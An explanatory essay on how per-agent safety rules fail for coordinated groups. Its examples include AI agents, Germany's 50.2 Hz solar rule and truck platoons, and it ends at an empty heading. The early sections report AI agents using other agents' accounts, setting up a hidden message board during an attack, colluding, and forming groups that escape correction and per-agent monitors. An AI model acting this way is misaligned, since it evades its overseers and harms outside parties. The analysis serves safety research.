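# When safety rules written for single AI agents meet coordinated groups

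## What a rule for a single agent assumes

Most safety rules for automated systems apply to one agent at a time. An agent is any system that chooses and carries out actions by itself, such as an automated vehicle, a trading program or a language model with tools. Traffic law sets a minimum following distance for each vehicle, and a website limits the requests from each account. A monitor, meaning a person or program that reads an agent's actions or reasoning and flags what looks unsafe, usually reads one agent's log. These rules are per-agent, meaning that an inspector can decide whether an agent complies by looking at that agent alone. This makes them easy to enforce, but they become less reliable when agents share information, imitate each other or act on a joint plan, because every agent can then comply while the group does what the rules were meant to prevent.

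Suppose a database can handle 130 open requests at once and 1,000 software agents use it. The operator allows each agent one open request at a time, and knows from experience that a typical agent has a request open a tenth of the time. On average, then, about 100 requests are open, which the database can handle. One morning all the agents receive the same news alert and query the database within the same second. The database stalls under the 1,000 requests, but the operator's log contains no violations because no agent had more than one request open.

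The database example is invented, but attackers have long exploited the same gap. In a distributed denial-of-service attack, many weak machines flood one server together. The survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that such attacks defeat defences built around the bandwidth of a single well-resourced attacker. A cap of 130 on the total number of open requests would have protected the database. Such a cap is a group rule, meaning that its condition concerns the combined behaviour of several agents.

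### Correlation, coordination and collusion

The right remedy for a surge like the one at the database depends on what caused it.

Correlation means that agents tend to do the same thing at the same time, whether or not they communicate, and a common cause is enough to produce it. SMARD, the German network regulator's electricity data platform, describes how operators of small solar installations feed power into the grid without regard to demand or price. They have no contact with one another, but they feed in power at the same times because they all depend on the sun. For language-model agents, the common cause may be the model itself. Few companies can afford to build the most capable models, so Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a small number of similar ones and share their weaknesses and biases.

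Coordination means that agents adjust their actions to one another, through messages, shared control or learned responses. It does not require a plan. In 2011 two simple pricing programs on Amazon repeatedly adjusted their prices for a biology textbook in response to each other, until both listed it at about $24 million. In a borderline case, an agent that knows it is dealing with a near-copy of itself may cooperate only because it expects the copy to choose as it does. The agents exchange no messages and don't react to each other's moves, but each takes the other into account.

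Collusion is coordination that harms outsiders or defeats a rule that binds the agents. Hammond and colleagues note that no universal definition exists, and that the word usually refers to secretive cooperation at someone else's expense. Secrecy and intent are poor tests for software, however, because it may be hard to say that a trading program intends anything, and the outsider's loss is the same whether or not the coordination was secret or intended. Coordination is not bad in itself, and their survey lists two failures that come from too little of it: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate.

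These distinctions affect which responses work. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes two ways many AI agents could start misbehaving at once. Bad ideas can spread from agent to agent, or something in the agents' shared environment, such as a company's code repository, can trigger the misbehavior in all of them. An observer would see much the same surge in both cases, but cutting communication between the agents would only stop the spread of ideas, not the effects of the shared repository. Anderson considers correlated failures less dangerous than deliberate plotting by a group, but thinks that AI developers and outside evaluators still underestimate them.

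### Four unstated assumptions

An operator who relies on a per-agent rule to protect something that many agents share takes four things for granted.

First, the operator expects agents to act independently. The database operator multiplied a typical agent's use by 1,000 and had capacity for 30 requests more than that. This is reasonable only if busy and idle agents balance out at any given moment.

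The operator also treats one identity as one actor. A rate limit, which caps how many actions an account or agent may take in a given time, restrains a person only if that person cannot easily open more accounts. This is doubtful with AI agents, because anyone who can run one copy of an agent can usually run many. Agents can also use accounts that other agents created. According to Anderson, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that instances of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had done this on the code-sharing site GitHub.

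Rules that restrict what each agent may see also depend on agents being unable to pass information to each other. Hammond and colleagues describe attacks in which actors with limited access each gather a fragment and then piece together something sensitive, even though the restriction on each actor works as designed. Closing the official channels may not be enough, since agents can open others. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents set up a hidden message board while attacking the company Hugging Face.

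Finally, anyone who checks agents one by one assumes that harm will be visible in a single agent's behaviour. A small experiment by Hammond and colleagues illustrates how such checks can miss it. The language model GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 news articles. Another model, GPT-3.5, then rewrote every article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with jokes. After each rewrite, the researchers tested how many of the questions GPT-3.5 could still answer from the text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 per cent at the start to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite, a loss of about four or five percentage points per rewrite. Someone reviewing any one rewrite might well let a loss of that size pass.

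These assumptions can fail separately, so a rule-maker has to check each one. One person may control a thousand accounts that never exchange a message, and many unrelated firms may all react to the same news alert.

### The arithmetic of a shared limit

The cost of getting independence wrong can be calculated. Let there be n agents, each active with probability p at any moment, and let r be the correlation between any two of them. Count an active agent as 1 and an idle one as 0. Each agent then has a variance of p(1 − p), and each pair has a covariance of r p(1 − p). Adding up n agents and n(n − 1) ordered pairs gives the variance of the number active:

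n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1) r]

The mean is np whatever the correlation, so for the database, where n is 1,000 and p is 0.1, it is 100. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures the typical distance from the mean and depends heavily on r.

| Correlation r | Standard deviation of the number active | Distance from the mean to a capacity of 130, in standard deviations | Capacity that would restore the margin of the first row |
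|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 3.2 | 130 |
| 0.01 | 31 | 0.95 | about 200 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 0.3 | about 400 |

With independent agents, the database overloads at roughly one moment in a thousand. Even a correlation of 0.01 raises that risk considerably, because the term (n − 1) r multiplies it by 999. An ordinary daily rhythm can produce a correlation of this size. If every agent is active 13 per cent of the time during the busy half of the day and 7 per cent during the quiet half, the average is still 10 per cent and r is exactly 0.01. During the busy half, the expected number of open requests is 130, which equals the database's capacity, so the database overloads a little under half of that time and about a quarter of the time overall.

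Someone comparing the logs of two agents would probably not notice a correlation of 0.01, because telling it from zero takes about 40,000 independent observations of the pair.

When agents are independent, the standard deviation grows only with the square root of n, so a large group is proportionally steadier than a small one, and a service can run safely with a thin margin. If agents are even slightly positively correlated, adding more of them helps less, because the standard deviation stays above a fixed share of the mean however large the group becomes. With p at 0.1 and r at 0.01, that share is 30 per cent.

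The formula covers agents that drift together by chance or habit, but not a coordinated group that chooses when to act. If the 1,000 agents behaved independently at 9,999 moments out of 10,000 and all sent a request at the remaining one, the correlation between any two agents over the whole record would be only about 0.0009. By the formula, the capacity of 130 would then be 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, a fairly comfortable margin, yet 1,000 requests would arrive at the chosen moment. The spread is of little use against such a group, so the operator has to compare capacity with the worst case, which is the number of agents times the cap on each. Building for the worst case would take nearly eight times the present capacity, almost all of it idle on an ordinary day. That expense is a large part of the case for adding a group rule.

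### From safe members to a safe group

The overloaded database illustrates a more general claim, that a group of safe agents need not be safe. Hammond and colleagues make this claim about AI broadly. A system may function as intended locally while contributing to significant harm globally, and even capable agents that faithfully serve their users and have very similar objectives can produce disastrous outcomes together. Later work applies the claim to particular kinds of safeguard. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that researchers developed most current safety methods with a single powerful system in mind. Li, Fung and colleagues reviewed 40 safety benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), and argue that evaluations of single agents cannot predict collusion or cascading failures.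 *AgentRFC* (2026) makes the same point about the protocols agents use to communicate, whose security properties can break once a bridge connects one protocol to another. Anderson cites a proof that a group of agents can fail to be corrigible even when each agent is corrigible, meaning willing to wait for human approval and to accept being switched off.

Two papers from 2026 give the claim a mathematical form. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) makes the simpler argument. If a forbidden outcome requires two capabilities and each of two agents has one of them, neither agent can reach the outcome alone, but together they can. Banks rely on the same principle when they give the keys to a two-lock vault to different people. Spera acknowledges that logicians and computer-security researchers have known the underlying fact for decades. The paper may be more useful for its finding that,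 of 900 records of AI agents using several tools, 42.6 per cent contained a step that needed more than one earlier result, as a travel itinerary needs both a flight and a hotel booking. This shows that the structure behind the proof is common in ordinary work, but not how often it leads to danger, since nearly any such step could be harmless.

Franco and Gershenson (2026) show in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that a list of approved agents cannot always allow every safe pair and exclude every unsafe one. Their example has two senders, each of which only transmits its own signal, and two receivers, each of which does something dangerous when it receives its matching sender's signal and otherwise does nothing. Each agent is safe alone, and so are the two mismatched pairs. A list that allows both mismatched pairs must include all four agents, so it also allows the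 matching pairs, which are unsafe. The list fails because it approves agents individually, while the danger depends on which agents are paired.

These agents are artificial examples, and proving that unsafe combinations exist doesn't tell us how many there are. Franco and Gershenson also show that an inspector who examines the whole group at once can in principle determine whether it is safe, if memory, message size and running time are finite. But the number of steps that may need checking grows exponentially with the number of agents, so this method is of little practical use for large groups.

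### Three ways to misfire

When the assumptions behind a per-agent rule fail, the rule can go wrong in three ways.

A rule written for a single agent can forbid joint behaviour that is safe. In a platoon, for example, vehicles travel in a line and use electronic links to coordinate speed and braking so that they can drive close together. A following distance that allows for a human driver's reaction time may keep them further apart than their safety requires.

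A rule for a single agent can be too weak and permit harmful joint behaviour, as the database operator's cap did. The cap was also too strict at other times. On a night when only ten agents are running, each could hold ten requests open without risk to the service, but the cap forbids it.

The response that a rule prescribes can also cause harm when many agents trigger it at once. This failure is the hardest to anticipate because the response may be right for each agent alone. Germany's electricity grid came close to a serious failure of this kind.

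### Germany's 50.2 Hz rule

Continental Europe's power grid runs at 50 hertz (Hz). As SMARD explains, the frequency stays at that level only while generation matches consumption. A surplus of power raises it and a shortage lowers it, and a deviation of more than 0.2 Hz triggers protection mechanisms.

One of those mechanisms was a rule for small generators. Michael Döring of the consulting firm Ecofys writes that, under requirements from 2005 and 2006, every generator on the low-voltage network had to switch off immediately if the frequency rose to 50.2 Hz. This makes sense for a single solar installation, because a high frequency means the grid has too much power, and switching off stops the installation from adding more. Solar power was then a negligible part of the German supply, so nobody needed to ask what would happen if all the installations switched off at once. By mid-2012 Germany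 had about 31 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity, around 70 per cent of it on the low-voltage network.

Every inverter, the device that feeds a solar panel's output into the grid, was by then comparing the same frequency with the same threshold. The page *Grid-related ancillary services* by BMWi, the German economics ministry, cites an Ecofys study which found that about 9 GW would shut down abruptly if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz in sunshine. The reserve of the whole European grid could make up for 3 GW. Döring puts the worst case at about 14 GW. Either loss would immediately turn the surplus into a severe shortage, and the frequency would plunge. According to BMWi, further plants with a total capacity of 27 GW would disconnect automatically at 49.5 Hz, when the grid was already short of power.

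No single installation posed any danger. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), from the technical body that writes Germany's grid connection rules, counted about 315,000 solar units that needed a retrofit, with a combined capacity of about 9 GW. That is an average of under 30 kilowatts each, or roughly a hundred-thousandth of the European reserve. An inspector who tested any one of them would have found it working correctly. The inverters sent no messages and had no common plan. Their behavior was correlated because the rule gave every device the same trigger.

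The collapse that engineers feared did not happen. The frequency in Germany reached 50.2 Hz during the Italian blackout of 2003 and the European grid failure of 2006, but solar capacity was still small. The evidence of danger comes from calculation and from those two events, and estimates of how large the danger was vary. This evidence persuaded the government, the grid operators and the solar industry association to act together. Maslo and Kasembe (2018), in *Mitigation Measures for Photovoltaics Retrofit*, later modelled the European grid and also treated the simultaneous disconnection of many small sources as a threat to its stability.

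FNN proposed two kinds of repair. Under the preferred one, an inverter reduces its output gradually as the frequency rises, and returns to normal only once the frequency has fallen back to 50.05 Hz. Where that was impractical, technicians would give different types of inverter different cut-off frequencies, so that they would disconnect a few at a time. Both are still per-agent rules, because each inverter measures the frequency and responds by itself, with no central controller or communication. But FNN now chose the responses of individual devices based on their combined effect.

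Correcting the rule was slower and more expensive than writing a better one at the outset would have been. New installations had to follow revised settings from January 2012, and an ordinance of July 2012 extended the requirement to existing installations above 10 kilowatts, with a deadline at the end of 2014. Most of the work required site visits, which limited progress to between 8,500 and 11,000 units a month. FNN estimated the cost of the solar retrofit at €65 million to €175 million. pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) reported delays because network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers all had to take part. Gradual reduction has been compulsory for solar inverters across Europe since 2018, and Clean Energy Wire reports that it has helped to steady the grid's frequency.

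## Following-distance laws and vehicle platoons

Unlike Germany's 50.2 Hz rule, following-distance laws tend to be too strict for vehicles that coordinate. Lawmakers wrote them for drivers who have to see the vehicle ahead slow down to know it is braking. In a platoon, a radio link sends the brake command to the truck behind almost as soon as the lead truck receives it.

### The gap a follower needs

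Suppose two trucks travel at the same speed v and the leader brakes as hard as it can. If its deceleration is a, it stops after v²/(2a). The follower continues at full speed for a reaction time t, covering a distance vt, and then brakes with deceleration b, which takes another v²/(2b). If the follower's brakes are no better than the leader's, the gap at the start must be at least the extra distance the follower travels:

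gap = v t + (v²/2) (1/b − 1/a)

The table applies this at 25 m/s, which is 90 km/h or 56 mph.

| Follower | Braking of follower and leader (m/s²) | Reaction term (m) | Brake term (m) | Gap needed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver, reacts in 1.5 s | 5 and 6 | 37.5 | 10.4 | 48 |
| Linked truck, reacts in 0.1 s | 5 and 6 | 2.5 | 10.4 | 13 |
| Linked truck, reacts in 0.1 s | 4 and 6 | 2.5 | 26.0 | 29 |
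| Linked truck, reacts in 0.1 s | equal | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

The link between trucks removes nearly all of the following distance needed for reaction time, but not the distance needed for differences in braking. A truck that brakes less sharply than the one ahead needs extra room however early it receives the signal, and that room grows with the square of the speed.

Operators can reduce the brake term by choosing the order of the trucks. If the truck with the better brakes goes second, the trucks are closest while both are still moving, and the gap between linked trucks shrinks by only about 15 cm before it starts to widen. The leader could also limit its braking to the follower's 5 m/s², but it would then take 62.5 m to stop instead of 52, so the 10 m saved between the trucks would be needed in front of the leader.

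Operators want short gaps mainly because they reduce air resistance. *Safe and Operationally Efficient Longitudinal Control of Autonomous Truck Platoons* (Hammerl, Seshadri and colleagues, 2025) models the follower's drag reduction as shrinking exponentially with distance. With values from the middle of the ranges the paper cites, a following truck's drag falls by about 10 per cent at 13 m and by about half a per cent at 48 m. A rule that keeps linked trucks at a human driver's following distance therefore removes almost all of this benefit.

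### What the statutes require

Many American states set a fixed following distance for trucks. A 2019 survey by the law firm Simon Law lists 21 of them, with distances from 100 feet in New Jersey to 500 feet in Michigan, Minnesota, Nevada and Wisconsin. The most common distance in the survey is 300 feet (91 m), listed for Alabama and nine other states. That is nearly twice what the human driver in the table needs and seven times what the linked truck needs with the same brakes. A fixed distance can also be too lenient, because it does not change with speed. New Jersey's 100 feet would protect the same human driver only up to about 38 mph.

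Other rules scale with speed. Alabama also has a general rule of 20 feet for every 10 mph, according to *Authorizing Automated Vehicle Platooning* (Scribner, 2019), a paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation. That is about 1.4 seconds of travel. Utah requires two seconds, which at 25 m/s is 50 m, close to the human driver's 48 m and almost four times the linked truck's 13 m.

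Many states set no numerical minimum but forbid drivers to follow more closely than is "reasonable and prudent" given the speed, traffic and road conditions. Utah has this clause as well as its two-second rule. A court could in principle accept 13 m as prudent for a linked truck, so such a clause may not need amending. However, the operator would have to find out from a police officer or a judge whether the gap is legal.

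North Carolina also requires drivers outside business and residential districts to leave enough space, whenever conditions permit, for an overtaking vehicle to move in safely. This duty has a different purpose, which is to protect other road users, and a radio link between two trucks doesn't help them.

### Who is exempt, and on what terms

The Utah Legislature's *Vehicle Platooning Amendments* (2018) exempted every vehicle in a "connected platooning system" except the leader from the two-second following rule. Such a system uses communication between vehicles to coordinate the speed and braking of the lead vehicle with those behind it. The exempt vehicles must still keep a reasonable and prudent distance. The leader is not exempt because nothing links it to the vehicle in front. Utah had previously exempted only approved test programmes outside urban areas. Both versions of the law also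 exempt funeral processions, a much older kind of coordinated group.

The North Carolina General Assembly's *Session Law 2017-169* (2017) exempts non-leading commercial vehicles in a platoon from the duties to keep a prudent distance and to leave room for overtaking vehicles. The exemption applies only on roads where the state's transport department has authorised platoons by ordinance, and the vehicles must travel close together "in a unified manner" using an electronically interconnected braking system.

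Minnesota requires platoon operators to get approval in advance. In 2019 its legislature considered a bill to exempt platoons from the state's 500-foot rule (Burress and Dalton, 2019), and it passed a platoon law that year. The current text, the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Vehicle Platoons*, requires an operator to submit a plan giving the route, the times and the spacing between vehicles. Approval lasts for a year at most and covers only freeways and expressways. A platoon may have no more than three vehicles, each with a licensed driver in the driver's seat monitoring its performance. The platoon must also give other vehicles reasonable room to change lanes and to enter or exit the road, which is roughly the protection that North Carolina removed.

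Simon Law's survey shows how much the terms varied elsewhere in 2019. Kentucky and Oklahoma limited platoons to two vehicles. Pennsylvania allowed three, with a driver in each and a visible marking on every truck. Texas kept the duty to maintain a clear distance and let drivers use a connected braking system to meet it.

The *Vehicle Platooning for Safety and Efficiency Act*, a model bill for state legislators from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), defines a platoon as a group of vehicles travelling at electronically coordinated speeds, at distances "closer than would be reasonable and prudent without such coordination". Indiana, Nevada and Oklahoma have similar definitions. Under this definition, coordination can make an otherwise reckless gap acceptable, but the coordination doesn't have to be good enough for the gap. Two trucks 3 m apart with badly matched brakes would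 qualify as a platoon, and the model act would exempt the second truck from every following-distance rule. Utah's version is safer on this point because it keeps the duty of prudence.

The laws of Utah, North Carolina and Minnesota set no standard for matching brakes or for the share of messages that must arrive, although Minnesota's transport commissioner can attach conditions to a plan. The exemptions also make the rule harder to enforce, because an officer who sees two trucks 13 m apart can't tell from the distance alone whether they are breaking the law. Trucks that began platooning on Interstate 70 in 2025 therefore carry a purple light that shows police when they are linked (Lockridge, 2025, *Truck Platoon in Operation on I-70*).

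### Lost messages

The 13 m gap depends on the brake command arriving within a tenth of a second. At 25 m/s, each additional tenth of a second of delay adds 2.5 m to the distance needed.

Chen and Cetinkaya (2025), in *A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis*, simulated ten cars travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). Each car transmitted its intended acceleration to the car behind every 0.1 seconds, but after each message that got through, the next seven failed, so a follower could be using a value up to 0.8 seconds old. The follower still had data on its distance from the car ahead and how fast that distance was changing. When the leader braked, cars collided if the time gap was below 0.675, 0.70 or 0.75 seconds, depending on how strongly the controller corrected errors in spacing and speed. Including the model's 5 m standstill distance, these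 time gaps correspond to target distances of about 25 to 27.5 m.

This is about twice the linked truck's 13 m, even though the leader in the simulation braked at only 1.2 m/s², a fifth of the rate in the table. The simulated cars responded slowly, taking 1.5 seconds to complete about 63 per cent of a change in acceleration, and they corrected their spacing smoothly, whereas the formula assumes full braking. The thresholds are therefore a poor guide to the gap a particular truck needs. The more general finding is that cars collided even under control settings designed to keep disturbances from growing along the line. Those settings assume frequent messages, and even with frequent messages they don't guarantee that the cars stay apart in an emergency stop.

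Chen and Cetinkaya also simulated random message loss. They ran 10,000 simulations for each of two control settings, with 80 per cent of messages lost. Under the better setting the cars usually stayed more than 8 m apart, but a few runs ended in a collision. A test programme with a few dozen emergency stops could easily have missed those cases. In another series, with different settings, the closest distance between cars fell sharply once losses passed 70 per cent.

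Minnesota relies on drivers to take control during a system malfunction and react as they would without the system, according to the Minnesota Department of Transportation's *Truck Platooning*. That works if the leader is cruising, since the driver behind can drop back. A driver going 2 m/s slower than the leader takes about 17 seconds to widen the gap from 13 m to 48 m. If the leader brakes hard before then, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react may not stop in time. The best protection is a link that rarely fails completely. Kratos, the company behind several American platoons, told MPR News (2023) that its trucks have redundant communication systems and braking actuators.

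### Unequal brakes

Hammerl and colleagues deal with braking by giving safety priority over everything else the controller does. One layer of their design keeps the spacing and another saves fuel, but a safety filter can override both. It requires each truck to keep a gap of at least

standstill distance + minimum time gap × own speed + (closing speed)² / (2 × guaranteed braking)

If the other layers request an acceleration that would risk breaking this limit, the filter substitutes the nearest acceleration it can allow. The last term is zero when both trucks travel at the same speed, so the first two terms must include the allowance for a follower with weaker brakes. For the trucks in the table, that allowance is 10.4 m, or about 0.4 seconds of travel at 25 m/s.

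The guarantee depends on the braking figure. A truck's real braking ability changes with its load, its tyres and the weather, so an operator has to use a figure for bad conditions or measure braking ability as the truck drives. The filter also uses the speed and commanded acceleration that the truck ahead broadcasts, so it is vulnerable to lost messages.

Because the brake term grows with the square of the speed, a gap that is dangerous on a motorway may be reasonable in town. In *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles*, Massow, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) kept ordinary production cars less than 3 m apart, with a spacing error under 20 cm, while the cars pulled away from a standstill, as at a traffic light. At 10 m/s, the formula gives a gap of 2.7 m for a linked follower braking at 5 m/s² behind a leader braking at 6 m/s², whereas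 a two-second rule would require 20 m.

Massow and colleagues accept that disturbances may grow down a line of cars with constant gaps, so they keep the line short. Each car receives a count from the car ahead, adds one and passes it on. A car whose count exceeds the limit switches to a gap that grows with speed, which splits the platoon. Chen and Cetinkaya found that constant gaps gave more clearance and better fuel savings than time gaps, even with half the messages lost. They tested this with gentle changes of speed, so the result does not show that constant gaps are safe in an emergency stop at motorway speed.

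### Cars cutting in

A car that pulls in between two linked trucks breaks the assumption behind the short gap. The second truck still receives messages from the first, but none from the car, which may brake independently. Cars also tend to stop faster than trucks. If the car can brake at 8 m/s² and the truck at 5 m/s², the truck needs about 23 m more to stop from 25 m/s, before counting any reaction time. An ordinary car in the middle of a 13 m gap would have about 4 m in front and 4 m behind.

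Minnesota's transport department says that when a car cuts in, the system widens the gap or pauses the platoon. Until there is enough room, the truck behind the car depends on its driver not braking hard. A short gap may deter most drivers from entering, which protects the platoon but can keep a driver from reaching an exit. Three 20 m trucks with 13 m gaps form a barrier 86 m long, and each additional truck adds 33 m. That is a good reason to cap the number of trucks as well as regulate the distance between them.

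### Platoons on the road in 2026

The platoons in recent American news are pairs of trucks with a person in each cab. One pair began carrying freight for EASE Logistics on Interstate 70 between Columbus, Ohio, and Indianapolis in April 2025. The driver of the first truck controls the speed and direction of the second, according to AASHTO Journal's *Ohio DOT, Indiana DOT Help Test Autonomous Trucks*. By August 2025, the trucks had covered more than 2,700 miles in platooning mode and made nearly 50 deliveries, according to CDLLife's *Automated platooning semi trucks achieved 2,700 miles as part of I-70 project* (2025). The schedule in the project presentation *Driving Change* ran to May 2026.

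In June 2026, two Kratos trucks set out on a trip of more than 2,500 miles from Charlotte, North Carolina, to a naval base in Southern California. A human drove the lead truck and a safety operator sat in the automated follower, according to CDLLife's *Platooning autonomous trucks haul ‘critical race equipment’ for NASCAR on 2,500-mile trek*.

Sugar-beet growers want to use platoons on smaller roads. In 2026, Minn-Dak Farmers Cooperative asked Minnesota legislators for permission, telling them the technology was "proven" after more than 100,000 miles. The cooperative's fleet drives 25 times that distance in a single hauling season. The mileage shows that the trucks can do the work, but it is too small to measure the rate of rare, serious crashes. The Minnesota Legislature's *HF 3553* (2026) would allow a pilot until 2030 on named state and county roads. Most of these roads are outside the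 present law, which Burress (2026) describes as limited to controlled-access highways. The bill would require county and state approval, and a report on safety and traffic. The last action listed by the bill tracker LegiList in *HF 3553* (2026) is from March 2026.

Freight companies are also running driverless trucks that do not follow a linked leader. Aurora was expanding its driverless freight service in July 2026 (Lockridge, 2026, *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*). EASE Logistics now uses two driverless electric trucks without cabs between its sites in Marysville, Ohio (Heavy Duty Trucking, 2026, *Einride Driverless Electric Trucks Begin Daily Freight Operations in Ohio*). A truck travelling alone gets no benefit from a platoon exemption. If it could detect braking ahead and respond within half a second, it would need a gap of 23 m with the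 brakes in the first row of the table, but Utah's two-second rule would still require 50 m.

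## Effects that no single vehicle's rule measures

A following-distance rule that is too strict for linked trucks can still leave some of their effects unregulated. It sets the minimum gap between a vehicle and the one ahead, but does not cover how that vehicle's braking affects those further back, or how a closely spaced line affects other drivers and the road. Even if every vehicle keeps a legal gap, a slight slowdown at the front can become a hard stop at the back.

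### How a slowdown grows

Suppose the first car in a line briefly slows by 3 m/s, and each follower slows by 1.1 times as much as the car ahead. The tenth follower then slows by 3 × 1.1¹⁰, or about 7.8 m/s. If the line was travelling at 25 m/s, the 23rd follower has to stop. With a ratio of 0.95, the tenth follower slows by only about 1.8 m/s. Engineers call a line "string stable" if a disturbance does not grow as it passes from vehicle to vehicle.

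The ratio depends on how quickly the speed changes. A car may follow a slow drift almost exactly but overreact when the car ahead speeds up and slows down every ten or twenty seconds. The standard test therefore treats a disturbance as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and compares the size of each wave in successive vehicles:

(size of the speed wave in one vehicle) / (size in the vehicle ahead) ≤ 1, at every frequency

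*V2I-Based Platooning Design with Delay Awareness* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) applies the same kind of test to spacing errors. A line of vehicles fails if the ratio is above 1 at even one frequency, because the wave at that frequency will dominate if the line is long enough.

A car can fail this test and still behave well on its own. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, distinguish string stability from local stability, which only requires a car to return to its target gap and speed behind a leader travelling at constant speed. In a common model of cruise control, the car's acceleration is

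k₁ × (actual gap − target gap) + k₂ × (speed of the car ahead − own speed)

The target gap is a fixed distance plus T seconds of travel at the car's own speed. If the car reacts without delay, any positive k₁ and k₂ make it locally stable. For string stability, the general condition that Korbmacher and colleagues give becomes, in this model,

k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2

A car that corrects its errors gently has small values of k₁ and k₂, so it needs a long time gap T.

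### Distance, time and delay

A vehicle can keep either a constant distance from the one ahead or a constant time gap, which means a longer distance at higher speed. Under a constant-distance policy, T is zero, so the left side of the condition is zero and no choice of k₁ and k₂ can satisfy it. Besselink and Johansson (2017) explain why in *String stability and a delay-based spacing policy for vehicle platoons*. A follower must copy every change of speed as it happens to hold an exact distance, so even perfect control passes on the whole disturbance.

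With a constant time gap, the target distance shrinks as the follower slows, so the follower can brake more gently than the vehicle ahead. If the vehicle ahead sped up and slowed down in a ten-second cycle, a follower that kept a half-second gap perfectly would pass on about 95 per cent of the variation in speed, and one that kept a one-second gap perfectly would pass on about 85 per cent.

Real vehicles react late, and this sets a minimum time gap. When the vehicle ahead slows, the follower keeps its old speed during the delay, and the distance between them shrinks. If the distance falls below the target, the follower has to drive slower than the vehicle ahead to regain it, and the next vehicle then has to respond to this larger slowdown. A longer time gap helps because the follower's target distance falls further as it slows, so it has less distance to regain. According to Wang and colleagues,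 cruise control that relies on the vehicle's own sensors needs a time gap of more than twice its delay, which is more than one second for a delay of half a second.

Messages shorten the minimum time gap because the follower can learn that the vehicle ahead is accelerating or braking before its speed has changed much. Massow and colleagues cite a proof that, if the follower makes full use of this information and messages arrive instantly, the minimum equals the longest lag in any vehicle's engine or brakes. They put the shortest gap demonstrated with a mixed group of real vehicles at 0.3 seconds. In a simulation of aggressive driving, *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026) found that disturbances still grew down the line with a gap of 0.2 seconds but not with gaps above 0.4 seconds.

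The linked truck's 13 m gap at 25 m/s is about half a second, so the truck could be string stable if the distance changes with speed. If the truck keeps 13 m at every speed, messages from the truck directly ahead are not enough for string stability. Massow and colleagues note that constant distances can be string stable when each vehicle also receives messages from the leader or from several vehicles ahead.

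### Road tests of cruise control

Adaptive cruise control, which many ordinary cars now have, uses the car's own sensors to keep a set time gap. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (*Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, 2019) tested seven 2018 car models from two makes over more than 1,200 miles. Each car followed a lead car through a series of speed changes, and they fitted the model above, with an added delay, to its responses. All seven cars were string unstable at both their shortest and longest gap settings.

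The researchers then put seven identical cars behind a leader, all at the shortest setting. The leader slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each follower braked more sharply than the one ahead, and the last fell below 25 mph, the minimum speed for its cruise control, which handed control back to the driver. The slowdown grew from 6 mph for the leader to 25 mph for the last car, an average increase of about 23 per cent per car.

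Gentle error correction also caused instability. One of the seven models had a fitted delay of only 0.15 seconds and a longest time gap of 2.02 seconds, far more than twice the delay. But it corrected errors so gently, with k₁ at 0.022 and k₂ at 0.116, that the left side of the condition comes to about 0.56 instead of the required 2. With those settings, it would need a gap of about 5.6 seconds even without any delay. Such gentle correction is comfortable for the car's occupants but can make the drivers behind brake harder. This fits Korbmacher and colleagues' explanation that commercial systems are unstable because manufacturers prefer smooth, comfortable driving.

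Instability is not peculiar to those two makes. Korbmacher and colleagues review other tests, including these:

| Test | Vehicles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four cars, 2014 | Same cars with and without messages | Unstable with sensors alone, stable with messages |
| Public roads, 2019 | Seven cars, nearly 500 km | Lines of more than three or four cars too unstable, with a risk of collision |
| AstaZero track, Sweden, 2020 | Five cars from four makers | Unstable, with response times of 1.7 to 2.5 seconds |
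| ZalaZONE track, Hungary, 2021 | Ten cars | Unstable |

The evidence on longer gaps is mixed. In simulations by Gunter and colleagues, the longest setting slowed the growth of disturbances in most models but did not stop it. An analysis of pooled test data in the review, however, found that longer gaps promoted stability. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) also describes the earlier findings as mixed. The production cars in these tests date from 2021 or earlier, and manufacturers may have changed their controllers since.

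Human drivers are a poor benchmark because they also amplify disturbances. In a 2008 experiment described by Korbmacher and colleagues, 22 people driving round a circular track produced a traffic jam without any obstacle. Gunter and colleagues accept that commercial cruise control may still do better than people. In a later experiment with 21 vehicles on a similar track, a single car using automatic control with a long time gap noticeably smoothed the traffic. So the aim should be better controllers rather than a return to manual driving.

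### Merging traffic

A string-stable platoon can still harm drivers outside it. At 25 m/s, an 86 m line of three linked trucks takes about 17 seconds to pass a car joining the road at 20 m/s, during which the car covers about 340 m. Ten trucks with the same 13 m gaps would take over a minute. The car's driver may run out of slip road first and have to brake or force a way in between two trucks. Each truck's following distance may be safe for the truck behind it, but the delay to the car depends on the length of the whole line.

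*Truck Platooning Impacts on Bridges* (Kozy, Bonachera Martin et al., 2025) cites a 2020 study of a highway corridor in the south-central United States, which found that platoons worsened traffic flow and safety at peak hours but performed well at other times. The researchers suggested limiting platoons to two trucks at peak hours. The result covers traffic as a whole, so blocked merging may explain only part of the peak-hour problem.

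### Trucks on a bridge

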